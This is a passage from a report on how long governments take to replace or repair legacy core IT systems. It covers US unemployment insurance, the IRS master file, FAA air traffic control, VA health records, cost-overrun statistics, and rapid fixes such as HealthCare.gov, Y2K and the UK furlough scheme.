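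Funding and benefit rules also mattered. Federal funding to run the programs fell by 30% after inflation between 1999 and 2019, and it falls when unemployment is low, which is when states have time to rebuild. In 2017, fewer than 8% of state agencies called their funding adequate. Earlier audits had also raised concerns about staffing (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, 2025). Benefits varied widely by state. Before the pandemic, Florida paid at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, while New Jersey paid up to $713 a week for 26 weeks, so a month's delay reduced spending more in New Jersey. Navarrete's 2.6-point estimate accounts for this difference.

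Old technology still made things worse. Nextgov's *Legacy tech hindered delivery of unemployment benefits during the pandemic, IG finds* (2021) reports that federal auditors found a "clear correlation" between modernization and the time to first payment, and that modernized states set up the new programs "significantly faster". Even so, Michele Evermore, who studied New Jersey's system and had worked on modernization at the Labor Department, told WPG Talk Radio that no state paid benefits on time in 2020. In ordinary times, COBOL states had a slightly smaller share of very late payments than other states. Their systems fell behind when claims surged and the rules changed at the same time, and states on newer technology coped somewhat better with the same shock.

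The Century Foundation, the National Employment Law Project and Philadelphia Legal Assistance had studied the effects of modernization before the pandemic. The researchers interviewed officials in more than a dozen states, visited Maine, Minnesota and Washington, and analyzed federal payment data. Many states paid faster after modernizing, but states also denied more claims and made worse decisions about them. The researchers attribute much of the rise in denials to stricter online checks that people were looking for work, which claimants found hard to complete. They think the states' biggest mistake was leaving workers and employers out of the design. A new system also makes new rules easier to enforce, which can help or hurt claimants depending on the rule.

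### Fraud

States paid an estimated $872.5 billion in pandemic-related unemployment benefits, according to an audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General. GAO has published more than one estimate of how much of that criminals took. Alms (2026), in *Trump is threatening state unemployment funds. Some states didn’t get the memo*, cites a conservative figure of $60 billion, about 7% of the total, and the Bipartisan Policy Center (2024) cites GAO's estimate of at least $100 billion, about 11%.

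The Bipartisan Policy Center blames both outdated computers and poor methods of detecting fraud. According to a summary in InsuranceNewsNet's *GAO Issues Report*, GAO found that the Labor Department and the states were not ready for fraud when the pandemic began, and that the rush to pay made the problem worse. The new program for the self-employed was an obvious weak point because states can normally ask a former employer why a job ended, but a self-employed applicant doesn't have one. The inspector general found that states also skipped required checks for improper payments.

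More checks would have stopped some of the theft, but they would also have delayed honest claimants. A state might receive 100,000 claims in a week, 10,000 of them false. Suppose an automatic identity check stops 9,000 of the false claims, but also 5% of the honest ones, or 4,500. Staff then have 13,500 claims to examine. If they can clear 1,500 a week, some honest people will wait nine weeks, and eight more weekly batches will have arrived by then. Without the check, the state would pay those 4,500 people on time, but it would also pay the 9,000 false claims.

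Michigan had modernized its unemployment system before the pandemic, but the new system wrongly flagged workers for fraud and cut off their benefits. New managers loosened its checks by turning off those that held up payments unnecessarily. Michigan then processed new benefits faster than all but one of the ten states with the most claims. The Century Foundation praised the change in 2020, before auditors had estimated how much fraud had occurred.

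In 2020, states changed core systems within weeks, and the haste made them easier to defraud. Identity checks are a form of hardening that a state can add without replacing its mainframe, and several states later did so with federal money.

### What states have rebuilt

States were replacing these systems slowly before the pandemic, and the first few began in the early 2000s. If 22 of 50 states left COBOL over about 18 years, the constant-rate formula used for GAO's federal systems gives a rate of about 3% a year and a median wait of a little over 20 years. That rate reflects ordinary times, when many states were not trying to replace their systems and those that tried often failed. As of 2016, states had abandoned 26% of their modernization projects, another 38% were late, over budget or missing important features, and 13% were still under way.

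In June 2023, three years after the surge, GAO counted 34 of 53 states and territories still using legacy technology for benefits, taxes or both. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) examined eight states and found that two had finished replacing their systems, in 2018 and 2021. The other six were replacing systems that were between seven and about 50 years old, and expected the projects to take two to seven years.

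New Jersey improved its service without replacing its mainframe. *New Jersey's Worker-centered Approach to Improving the Administration of Unemployment Insurance* (Evermore, 2023) describes the approach as small fixes for big gains. Staff collected feedback from claimants, mapped the obstacles they met, and built a new application form that works on phones and takes 48 minutes less to complete. The state became a federal pilot in late 2021. NASCIO's *NJ Digital Experience Agency Program Solutions* (2025) reports that 460,469 people had applied through the new form since September 2023, but the mainframe behind it was still running COBOL after more than 40 years. The same document describes the old system as brittle and something of a "black box", which it says keeps staff from making necessary updates. If Congress created another program, New Jersey might take applications smoothly but would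 still have to change the old code to pay claimants.

Evermore explained in Route Fifty's *Inside the Department of Labor’s collaboration with New Jersey* (2024) that other states can't simply copy the form because their policies and procedures differ.

New York replaced its entire unemployment system at once, after at least nine years of work and about $188 million. The pandemic exposed the old system's weaknesses but also interrupted the project, delaying the replacement. Campbell and Chen (2026) reported in *NY unemployment recipients brace for delays during system upgrade* that the state planned to shut down the entire system for nine to 12 days from November 2, 2026, to move more than 5 billion records, while about 106,000 people were claiming benefits each week. Officials had considered moving in stages, with several shorter shutdowns, but decided on a single one. The new system was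 running by November 13, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *New York launches upgraded unemployment insurance system* (2026).

Michigan fully launched a new unemployment system on November 9, according to the Daily Press article *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026). The system it replaced was only 14 years old, so even a state that had modernized before the pandemic has had to do so again.

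### The federal money

Congress approved $2 billion in 2021 to improve unemployment systems and later cut it to $1 billion. In May 2023 the Department of Labor offered states up to $600 million to modernize their technology, but a budget law that year reduced this to about $200 million. Across all its programs the department awarded more than $780 million, and states completed over 225 projects, according to Nextgov's *Labor cancels unemployment modernization grants for states* (2025). Some of these projects added identity checks or better tools for spotting fraud.

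Andrew Stettner, who had led the federal effort, told Axios that by December 2024 states had spent only $2 million of the $204 million in federal money for technology (reported in Newsmax, 2025). Most were still planning and buying. They had spent about $100 million of the $219 million intended to make benefits easier to reach. Even with a recent disaster and federal grants, states took more than a year just to start large technology projects.

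The Labor Department terminated every active grant in May 2025, before states had finished using the money, as it confirmed in *ARPA Grant Frequently Asked Questions* (Department of Labor, 2025). States had expected to have until the end of 2028, and Evermore estimated that up to $400 million was unspent. The department argued that the previous administration had wasted the funds on bureaucracy and projects about equitable access. Those access grants made up about 28% of the money awarded, according to *White House cuts aid for state unemployment systems* (Axios, 2025), so the objection does not cover most of what the department canceled. It has some support on the access grants themselves, because *ETA Did Not Ensure ARPA Grants Demonstrated Improvements* (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, 2025) found that the department had not made sure they produced results. Stettner replied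 that canceling the grants also cut work against fraud.

In June 2026 the department threatened to withhold the money states use to run their programs unless they did more about fraud. Alms reports that the department had not yet told states what they would have to do. The department can withhold only all of this funding, not part of it, and most states have no other money for running their programs. If the department carried out its threat, those states could not pay for the fraud checks it wants.

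## How long have the largest replacement programs taken?

The 11-year median wait estimated from GAO's list excludes anything an agency tried before GAO listed its system, which can be decades of work for the largest core systems. Auditors have followed a few of these replacement programs from the time they were first promised, in US tax administration, air traffic control and veterans' health care, and in the UK's health service.

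### The IRS master file

The Individual Master File holds every individual taxpayer's account, and nearly every other IRS system depends on its output. Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024) dates the file to the 1960s, while Matthews gives 1970. The agency's attempts to modernize go back to the 1970s, according to *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, a summary by the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group.

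One of these attempts, Tax Systems Modernization, began in 1986 and was due to run until 2001. In early 1997, a senior IRS official admitted that the new systems, which had cost about $4 billion, did not work in the real world.

The next attempt, the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), moved taxpayers to a new database in groups, starting in 2004 with those who filed the simplest returns. This let the IRS avoid the risk of moving everyone at once. But while some taxpayers remained in the old file, programmers had to write each year's tax changes into both systems. The IRS abandoned CADE in 2009.

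Its successor, CADE 2, began the same year and has cost far more. According to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025), the IRS spent $2 billion on replacing the master file between 2009 and September 2024. The program copied taxpayer data into a modern database and let the IRS update accounts daily instead of weekly, but the old file still does the core processing. The IRS first planned to replace some of the file's main functions by 2014 and later moved that date to 2023, which extended the planned schedule from five years to 14.

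The work was not finished by 2023 either. It includes a new processing engine in a modern programming language, which TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for taxes, audited in *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024). In 2024 the IRS postponed the switch to the engine until after the 2025 filing season, at a cost of up to $70 million. An agency can hardly change its main tax system during filing season, so a project that misses the start of the season by a few weeks may be delayed by most of a year.

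In March 2025, the IRS paused all its modernization programs. It told GAO that it was reconsidering its priorities. Reuters' *US IRS pauses modernization investments to evaluate AI technology* (2025) quoted an official who linked the pause to new AI tools. An IRS technology executive told reporters that modernization was decades behind schedule, according to The Washington Times (2025). By June, the agency had drafted nine initiatives to replace its 23 programs. Before the pause, the IRS had expected to finish replacing the master file in fiscal year 2028. The old file was still in use in 2026.

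The agency's leadership and staff also changed quickly. GAO counted seven commissioners in the first eight months of 2025, and the National Taxpayers Union reports that 23% of IT staff left. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the IRS has since hired more than 4,000 people, but that this barely changed its total headcount after a cut of more than a quarter.

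As at Homeland Security, work could be on schedule within a program that was years late. According to GAO, the IRS delivered 181 of 190 modernization projects (95%) within 15 days of the planned date in fiscal year 2024. Lack of money was not the main constraint that year. Congress had provided $4.8 billion for modernization in 2022, yet the master file program spent only $267 million of the $338 million it had planned for the year. The IRS attributed the underspending to contract changes, unused labor and work postponed to the next year.

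### Air traffic control since the 1980s

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced a plan to modernize air traffic control in the early 1980s, expecting it to take about ten years and cost $12 billion. The centerpiece was the Advanced Automation System, which would give controllers new computers and displays. The FAA allowed the system's most important functions no more than three seconds of downtime a year, and it kept changing its requirements. The system's estimated cost rose from $2.5 billion to $7.6 billion. In 1994 the FAA canceled most of the program after spending $2.6 billion, $1.5 billion of which GAO considered wasted.

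The FAA then divided the work into smaller projects, some of which succeeded. In 2003 it started a new program to replace the computers that track high-altitude flights. It planned to finish in 2010, but early trials in Salt Lake City exposed serious software problems. The new computers were running at all 20 centers in the contiguous United States by March 2015, at a cost of about $2.5 billion. The successful program took 12 years and ended about three decades after the first plan.

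According to Skinner (2026), in *FAA Upgrade Called 'Absolute Failure' During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing*, the wider NextGen modernization dates to 2003. It was meant to transform air traffic control by 2025, and GAO found that the FAA had spent just over $14 billion on it by 2022. At a hearing on December 1, 2026, Representative Troy Nehls claimed that the FAA had deployed less than 20% of NextGen and called it an "absolute failure". NextGen did include a working network of ground stations that receive satellite-derived aircraft positions, so that description is too harsh. But much of the old equipment is still there. In a 2023 assessment that GAO reviewed, the FAA found 51 of its 138 air traffic systems unsustainable, for reasons such as a lack of spare parts.

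The FAA's current overhaul, announced in May 2025, is supposed to deliver a new system by the end of 2028. Three and a half years would be very fast by the FAA's standards. Congress has approved $12.5 billion, and the administration wants another $50.1 billion. The FAA administrator says only about $10 billion of the extra money would go to upgrading the system, and most of the rest would pay for towers and other buildings.

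### The ground stop of November 13, 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the FAA halted departures across the country because radar feeds and radio links were failing at 17 of its 22 regional centers. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. The stop was the longest since September 11, 2001. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began, and all landed safely, according to the FAA statement reproduced in Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Airlines and other operators canceled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop.

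The first explanation for the ground stop was old equipment. Konkel (2026) reported it that evening in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop*, along with officials' statement that they saw no sign of a cyberattack. Within days, the FAA said that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had overwhelmed its network, with excess traffic coming from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas.

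On November 30, L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. It said a recent change from copper wire to fiber had made the problem worse (Hanson 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

AP's *Kan. Congresswoman grills FAA boss on nationwide groundstop* (2026) covers the latest official finding, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford's December 1 testimony. Technicians tried and failed to install a new router at El Dorado on October 21. On November 13 a technician tried again, unaware that the main fiber line had a fault. The router did not configure properly, but the technician forced the installation through. This set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line. The messages spread through the network and overwhelmed older routers that direct radar and radio signals.

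These explanations are mostly consistent. The installation set off the flood, and the older routers could not handle it. The companies disagree about which device or setting was at fault. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new routers, believes its device worked as the installer configured it. L3Harris said it had asked a router manufacturer to change its software, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it had received no such request. Cisco, which made the older routers, has not commented.

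Bedford's account of a faulty line at El Dorado also does not explain why a router installed in Amarillo a few weeks earlier malfunctioned. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told AP that everyone involved has reason to avoid responsibility because lawsuits are likely.

Both the legacy network and the modernization work contributed to the outage, although the FAA blamed the network and not the modernization. The trouble started with new equipment, during work to replace old copper wire with fiber, and the old network let a local mistake spread to most of the country. Technicians had installed the same type of router at least 68 times without incident, so even a familiar upgrade can fail badly under unexpected conditions. The outage is a reason to replace the old network and to do so carefully. One outage can't show that old technology fails more often than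 new technology.

The incident matters for security even though nobody attacked the network. Bedford said it had exposed "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design. If one misconfigured device at a remote site can disrupt 17 centers, an attacker who controlled such a device might be able to do the same.

The FAA reduced that risk without replacing the network. L3Harris stopped the flood by blocking the two sites, and within days the FAA had switched off the broadcast function on about 60 similar routers. These compensating controls took hours or days in a system whose replacement has taken decades. Better monitoring might have made the response faster. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy faulted L3Harris for taking too long to find the problem, and told Congress on December 2 that the department must watch its contractors more closely, according to AP's *Duffy says better oversight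 of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026).

### Health records for US veterans

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began building its own health record system, VistA, in the late 1970s. Like the Indian Health Service's system, it is written largely in MUMPS and differs from site to site. Doctors generally liked it, but it was expensive to maintain and did not exchange records easily with the military's system.

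VA began trying to modernize VistA, its health record system, in 2001. In 2011 VA and the Department of Defense planned to build a shared health record by 2017, but they dropped the plan in 2013 after spending about $564 million. In 2018 VA stopped trying to build its own system and signed a ten-year contract worth up to $10 billion for a commercial one from Cerner, which Oracle later bought. VA expected to install it everywhere by 2028.

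The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, switched in October 2020, and four more sites had followed by the middle of 2022. VA's inspector general found that the new system had sent more than 11,000 orders for care, such as referrals to specialists, to a queue that clinicians didn't know existed. VA staff linked the problem to harm in 149 cases. In April 2023 the department suspended almost all further installations so it could fix the system. A site in North Chicago that VA shares with the military switched in March 2024.

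VA had installed the system at six of about 170 sites by the end of 2025, or slightly more than one a year. It scheduled 13 more for 2026 and hoped to finish as early as 2031, which would require an average of about 27 sites a year from 2026 to 2031. That would be a very large increase, even allowing for the nearly three years when VA deliberately held back and for the fact that later sites can use lessons from earlier ones.

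The expected cost has roughly doubled from VA's early estimate of $16.1 billion. In 2022 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, estimated $32.7 billion for installation and another $17.1 billion for running the system afterward.

The Department of Defense bought the same product in 2015. Like VA, it had problems and paused after its first sites, but it finished installing the product at its hospitals and clinics in March 2024, about two years later than planned. So the software alone can't explain VA's difficulties.

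### The UK's National Programme for IT

The British government launched the National Programme for IT in 2002 to give every patient in England an electronic record by 2010. It signed contracts worth about £6 billion, most of them with a few large suppliers that would each serve a whole region. Hospitals had little say in the choice, and many found that the systems didn't suit the way they worked. Two of the main suppliers had left by 2008. In 2011 the government announced that it was dismantling the program. In 2013 the expected total cost was £9.8 billion.

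It is fair to call the program abandoned, but the part that failed was the detailed hospital record. The health service kept a national broadband network, a system for sharing X-ray images and the central service that links patient records. Hospitals could use these shared tools without changing how they treated patients.

A later British program was also years late, but it worked. Universal Credit combines six benefits into one, and ministers planned to have every claimant on it by October 2017. In 2013 the department in charge restarted the program after serious problems, writing off at least £34 million of software. A mostly in-house team then built a second version, which reached every job center in December 2018. In the second half of March 2020, about 950,000 people applied, and the department paid most of them on time. US states faced a similar surge that spring and did much worse.

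### The programs compared

The costs below mix money spent with estimates and approved funding, so they show scale and do not allow a precise ranking.

| Outcome | Program | Start | First promised finish | Cost | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | FAA computers for high-altitude flights | 2003 | 2010 | About $2.5 billion | In use at all 20 centers since 2015 |
| Finished | Military health record | 2015 | 2022 | $4.3 billion (initial contract) | In use at all hospitals and clinics since 2024 |
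| Partly finished | IRS master file (CADE 2) | 2009 | 2014, for some main functions | $2 billion by September 2024 | Paused in 2025; old file still in use |
| Partly finished | NextGen | 2003 | 2025 | Just over $14 billion by 2022 | Some parts in use; a new overhaul has begun |
| Partly finished | Current air traffic overhaul | 2025 | End of 2028 | $12.5 billion approved; $50.1 billion more sought | Under way |
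| Partly finished | VA health record | 2018 | 2028 | $32.7 billion estimated for installation | Six sites by the end of 2025; finish planned for 2031 |
| Abandoned | IRS Tax Systems Modernization | 1986 | 2001 | About $4 billion | Ended in the 1990s |
| Abandoned | FAA Advanced Automation System | Early 1980s | 1996 | $2.6 billion | Mostly canceled in 1994 |
| Abandoned | Shared VA and military record | 2011 | 2017 | About $564 million | Dropped in 2013 |
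| Abandoned | UK National Programme for IT | 2002 | 2010 | £9.8 billion expected | Dismantled from 2011; some parts survive |

The two finished programs took 12 and nine years, and both were fairly narrow in scope. The FAA replaced the computers for one stage of flight, and the military installed a product that hospitals elsewhere already used. Both also followed earlier failures, and the totals exclude the years spent on them.

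These programs are famous because they were large and troubled, so they are a biased sample. They show that a replacement can take decades, but not how often that happens.

### How often IT projects overrun

Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier, researchers at Oxford, have collected planned and actual results for thousands of IT projects. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), they studied 1,471 projects with an average budget of $167 million. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one in six projects went over budget by an average of 200% and over schedule by almost 70%.

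Most projects cost roughly what their planners expected, but a minority cost several times as much, so the 27% average overrun describes few of them. The extreme sixth, which overran by 200% on average, contributes about 33 percentage points to that figure (200% divided by six). The other five-sixths must therefore have finished about 8% under budget on average.

Later figures are more extreme. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner give an average cost overrun of 73% for IT projects. The 18% of projects in the tail, defined as an overrun of at least 50%, had an average overrun of 447%. These figures imply that the other 82% averaged about 9% under budget.

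*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, fitted a power law to the cost overruns of 5,392 projects. Under a power law, very large overruns are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The researchers suggest that this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a problem in one part forces changes in others, which cause further problems. Their computer simulation showed that such chain reactions can produce a heavy tail, though this doesn't prove that they caused the real overruns.

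### Why the average is a poor forecast

Suppose that *R* is a project's final cost divided by its planned cost, and that ratios above 1.5 follow a power law. Using the 18% from *How Big Things Get Done*, the chance of exceeding some larger ratio *r* is

P(*R* > *r*) = 0.18 × (1.5 / *r*)^*α*.

A smaller *α* means a heavier tail. The average ratio among the tail projects is 1.5*α* / (*α* − 1). An average overrun of 447% means a ratio of 5.47, which gives an *α* of about 1.38. On these assumptions, about 7% of projects cost more than three times their budget, and 1.3% cost more than ten times.

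A planner with records of 20 past projects has only about a 23% chance of seeing at least one tenfold project among them. Most such planners will see none and will set aside too little. If the records do include one, it adds at least 45 percentage points to the average overrun, so the planner may expect far too large an overrun on an ordinary project. More records help only slowly. When *α* is below 2, the variance in this model is infinite, and one new extreme case can shift an average that seemed settled after thousands of projects.

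A forecast of the chance of exceeding a given limit is more useful than an average delay. An agency that must finish by 2030 needs to know whether its chance of doing so is 50% or 90%, and it can't work that out from the average.

The tail matters even more when a country depends on several systems. If each of ten independent projects has an 18% chance of landing in the tail, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%. A government should therefore expect at least one of its core system projects to fail badly, even if most go reasonably well.

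Extreme delays seem to be rarer than extreme cost overruns. In *Overspend? Late? Failure?* (2012), Budzier and Flyvbjerg examined 1,355 public IT projects that lasted about three years on average. The typical project had no cost overrun, and projects took an average of 24% longer than planned, which is less than nine months for a three-year project. By contrast, the IRS's five-year stage took at least 14 years, an overrun of at least 180%. Each additional year of project length added about four percentage points to the average cost overrun. The typical government IT project is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to replace a master file, and vice versa.

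### Criticism of the data

Some widely quoted figures on IT failure are unreliable. The Standish Group, a consultancy, reported in 1994 that IT projects ran 189% over budget on average. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006), in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, compared this with other surveys of the period, most of which found average overruns of around 30%. They suspected that Standish had asked people for stories of failure, and noted that it had not explained its methods well enough for anyone to check them. Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, showed that Standish's definition of success rewards organizations that pad their budgets, because finishing far below an estimate counts as a success.

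The Oxford data are better, but outsiders cannot easily check them either, because organizations shared much of the information in confidence. Organizations that keep good records and agree to share them may also run their projects better than most. Comparing planned and final costs is also difficult for canceled projects, which never deliver what their budgets were meant to buy, and for unfinished ones, such as the IRS's, which have no final cost yet. Leaving out either kind would make the record look better than it is.

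The choice of starting estimate can have the opposite effect. If an agency guesses $50 million for a project, then doubles what the system must do and signs a contract for $100 million, a final cost of $110 million is a 120% overrun measured from the guess but only 10% measured from the contract. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that Flyvbjerg's earlier work on transport exaggerated overruns in this way, by using early estimates that preceded changes in scope. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the right starting point is the estimate decision-makers relied on when they approved the project. Flyvbjerg has the better argument for forecasting, since anyone planning a new system has only the early estimate. But an overrun measured from that estimate can reflect added scope rather than poor work.

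The power law is also statistically uncertain, because other heavy-tailed curves, such as the log-normal, can look almost the same in the available data. The curves differ most for the rarest and largest overruns, so the 1.3% chance of a tenfold cost is much less certain than the finding that a sizable minority of projects go very badly.

### Public and private projects

Flyvbjerg and Budzier found little difference between public and private projects in their 2011 sample. Private companies also have old systems, missed deadlines and failed replacements, but no public auditor describes them in detail. Government failures are widely reported partly because governments are more open about them.

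The comparison is weak, however, because 92% of the sample came from public agencies. That leaves roughly 120 private projects, of which only about 20 would be extreme if the rate was one in six. In a heavy-tailed distribution, two or three very large failures could noticeably change the private average. The sample gives no good reason to think that companies replace such systems much faster, but it includes too few private projects to rule out a substantial difference.

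## What is the fastest a government has built or repaired a core system?

Governments have sometimes taken only weeks to change systems that millions of people depend on, even where replacing one takes decades. Auditors and agencies have published dates and results for four of the best-known cases.

| Case | Kind of change | Time taken | Scale | Left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov, 2013 | Repair | 40 days from new leadership to a usable site | 5.4 million people chose a plan by spring 2014 | Automatic payments to insurers |
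| US year-2000 work, 1997–1999 | Mostly repair | 31 months from the first progress report to near-completion | Critical systems of 24 agencies | Replacement of the old systems |
| UK furlough payments, 2020 | New service beside old systems | 31 days from announcement to opening | 9.6 million jobs by September 2020 | Many fraud checks; help for people whose income HMRC could not verify |
| Estonian identity cards, 2017 | Repair | 65 days from warning to blocking the flawed certificates | 800,000 cards | More than half of the blocked cards, a month later |

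### HealthCare.gov

The 2010 health insurance law gave the US government until January 2014 to open an insurance marketplace in every state that did not run its own. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) opened the HealthCare.gov website on October 1, 2013, three and a half years after the law passed. Six people managed to choose a plan that day, according to the health department's inspector general, HHS OIG (2017).

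Less than a week before the launch, CMS discovered that the site could serve far fewer people at once than planned, and asked its hosting company to double the capacity in 72 hours. The company did so, renting planes to fetch hardware. The site still failed because every visitor had to pass through one account system, and the contractor that built it had not known it would be the only way in. That bottleneck also kept programmers out, so they could not see how bad the code behind it was.

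On October 22 the health department announced new leadership for the repair, and engineers from technology companies joined the existing contractors. They decided to fix the existing code because starting over would have taken too long. CMS brought programmers and policy staff together in one command center and assigned work by skill, regardless of employer. It also bought monitoring tools. One engineer recalled that the team had often learned of outages from CNN before then.

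CMS's *HealthCare.gov Progress and Performance Report* (2013) lists more than 400 fixes by December 1. The site's uptime rose from 42.9% in the first week of November to 95.1% by the end of the month, and page load times fell from eight seconds to less than one. ThinkAdvisor's *CMS* (2013) reports that the share of people with the right documents who could complete an application online rose from about 35% to about 80%.

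The Senate Republican Policy Committee (2013) objected that HealthCare.gov still failed a fifth of its users, and that an official had testified that as much as 40% of its critical infrastructure did not exist yet. The committee opposed the Affordable Care Act, but it was right that much was missing. In early 2016, CMS was still finishing the automated system for paying insurers. The manual method it used in the meantime did not let it confirm that payments for individual policies were accurate.

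CMS also opened the site before it had finished security testing, so it relied on a six-month interim authorization and did not sign a full one until March 2014. A hacker broke into a test server that summer, though investigators knew of no leak of private information.

### The year-2000 repairs

Programs that stored years as two digits could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. In 2000, a benefits program calculating the age of someone born in 1935 would subtract 35 from 00 and get −35. Programmers could widen every year to four digits, which meant the same laborious changes as widening the pension field in the earlier example. Or they could leave the data alone and change each program to read 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049. This method, called windowing, was quicker but put off the problem for 50 years.

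A federal interagency group on the Year 2000 problem first met in late 1995, but in May 1997 only 21% of the critical systems at the 24 major agencies were ready, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). In December 1997 the White House budget office moved the completion target up eight months, to March 1999, and in February 1998 the president created a council to oversee the work. Only 13 of the 24 agencies met the new target, but by then 92% of the critical systems were ready, as GAO told Congress in April 1999. By December the figure was 99.9%.

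The constant-rate formula used earlier for GAO's list of legacy systems allows a rough comparison. Between mid-May 1997 and the end of March 1999, about 1.88 years, the share of systems that were not ready fell from 79% to 8%, so

*λ* = ln(79 / 8) / 1.88 ≈ 1.22 a year.

At that rate, agencies finish half of the remaining systems about every seven months. The equivalent figure for the replacements on GAO's list was about 11 years, so the year-2000 repairs went roughly 19 times faster. The true ratio is probably smaller, because GAO deliberately chose hard cases, while the year-2000 count includes every system an agency called critical, some of which needed little work. The year-2000 count also relies on agencies' own reports of their readiness.

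The FAA shows how much one agency's speed can vary. In January 1998, less than four years after it canceled most of the Advanced Automation System, it had no central year-2000 program, no complete list of its critical systems and no schedule. GAO reported that it was severely behind. The FAA then set up a strong program office, and by September 1999 GAO considered its progress excellent. When 2000 began, a system that warns of dangerous winds near runways failed at eight sites, and all eight were working again in about two hours.

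More than half of the estimated spending on Year 2000 repairs was still to come 15 months before the deadline. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) puts the agencies' reported costs at about $72 million in fiscal year 1996, $830 million in 1997 and more than $2.7 billion in 1998, while the estimated total had grown from $2.3 billion to $8.7 billion. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money in October 1998. Agencies also brought back retired staff without cutting their pensions or pay, and bought new products that partly automated the repairs.

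Agencies postponed other technology projects, including some computer security work, to free up people and money. They also left most of the old systems in place. The four oldest systems on GAO's 2019 list got through the year 2000 and were still running decades later.

### Was the year-2000 work needed?

Because so little went wrong on January 1, 2000, some critics concluded that governments had wasted most of the money. Their best evidence is that countries such as Italy and Russia spent far less and also had few serious problems. Defenders of the spending reply that the repairs prevented the problems.

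The failures that did occur support one of the defenders' claims, that the fault was real and could stop a system. A ground station that processed data from US intelligence satellites failed at the rollover and was not fully working again until January 3. By mid-February, Medicare contractors had received at least 50,475 claims with service dates of 1900 or 2099, and an official traced most of them to health care providers that had not upgraded their systems.

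Other failures support the critics. When Oregon's system for updating food stamp records broke down, the state had a new one running the next business day, with no reported effect on operations. Waiting for such a system to fail and then fixing it might have been cheaper than checking everything beforehand. The same approach would have been reckless with a national payment system, where thousands of small errors could have spread through the records before anyone noticed.

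The comparison with other countries is also weaker than it looks. Some of them relied less on computers, and software makers had already repaired products sold worldwide. A Senate committee quoted by GAO found that companies and countries that started late benefited enormously from what others had learned. The core repairs were probably necessary, but some of the $8.7 billion was probably spent on work that wasn't. If many systems needed only a check, the rate calculated above partly measures how fast agencies can inspect and test systems, and overstates how fast they can rewrite them.

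### The UK furlough scheme

On March 20, 2020, the British government announced that it would pay 80% of furloughed workers' wages, up to £2,500 a month each. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, began taking claims online on April 20. The National Audit Office's *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) reports that the system took four weeks to build. HMRC's IT staff told the auditors that a major project normally takes them 18 to 21 months, and even a small one takes eight to 13.

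The design of the scheme kept the job small. HMRC paid employers, who passed the money on through their usual payrolls, so it dealt with 1.2 million employers rather than 9.6 million workers. It accepted only employers already in its payroll tax records, and it built the website under an existing supplier contract. US states had a harder task that spring because their new program for the self-employed brought in millions of people for whom they had no wage records.

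Britain's audit office contacted its counterparts in 20 countries and found that most of those governments had started paying sooner than Britain did. Almost all of them, including Germany and France, had an existing scheme they could adapt.

HMRC skipped much of its usual paperwork, such as business cases and detailed comparisons of options. The head of HMRC accepted responsibility for the furlough scheme on spoken advice, and the formal written advice came after the announcement. HMRC also paid claims without first asking for the amount claimed for each employee. It considered telling employees that their employers had claimed for them, which would have exposed some cheating, but decided there were too many people to contact. In the auditors' survey, 9% of furloughed workers said they had worked at their employer's request while on leave, which broke the rules.

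Relying on tax records also left people out. Up to 2.9 million people could not use the furlough scheme or a similar one for the self-employed. Ministers had chosen to exclude some of them, while others, such as the newly self-employed, had no tax return that HMRC could check.

Fraud and error cost an estimated £4.5 billion across the two schemes, or nearly 4.6% of the £96.9 billion spent, according to The Independent's report on a later audit. GAO estimated in 2023 that fraud alone took a larger share of US pandemic unemployment benefits, 11% to 15%. The two countries' auditors used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the view that paying only people already in government records is one of the quickest ways to limit fraud.

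### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to log in and sign documents in close to 5,000 public and private services. The chip on each card signs with a secret number, called a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. On August 30, 2017, an international team of researchers warned Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) about a weakness in the chips. RIA disclosed the warning six days later in *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017). The chips generated their keys in a way that could let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one and then impersonate the cardholder.

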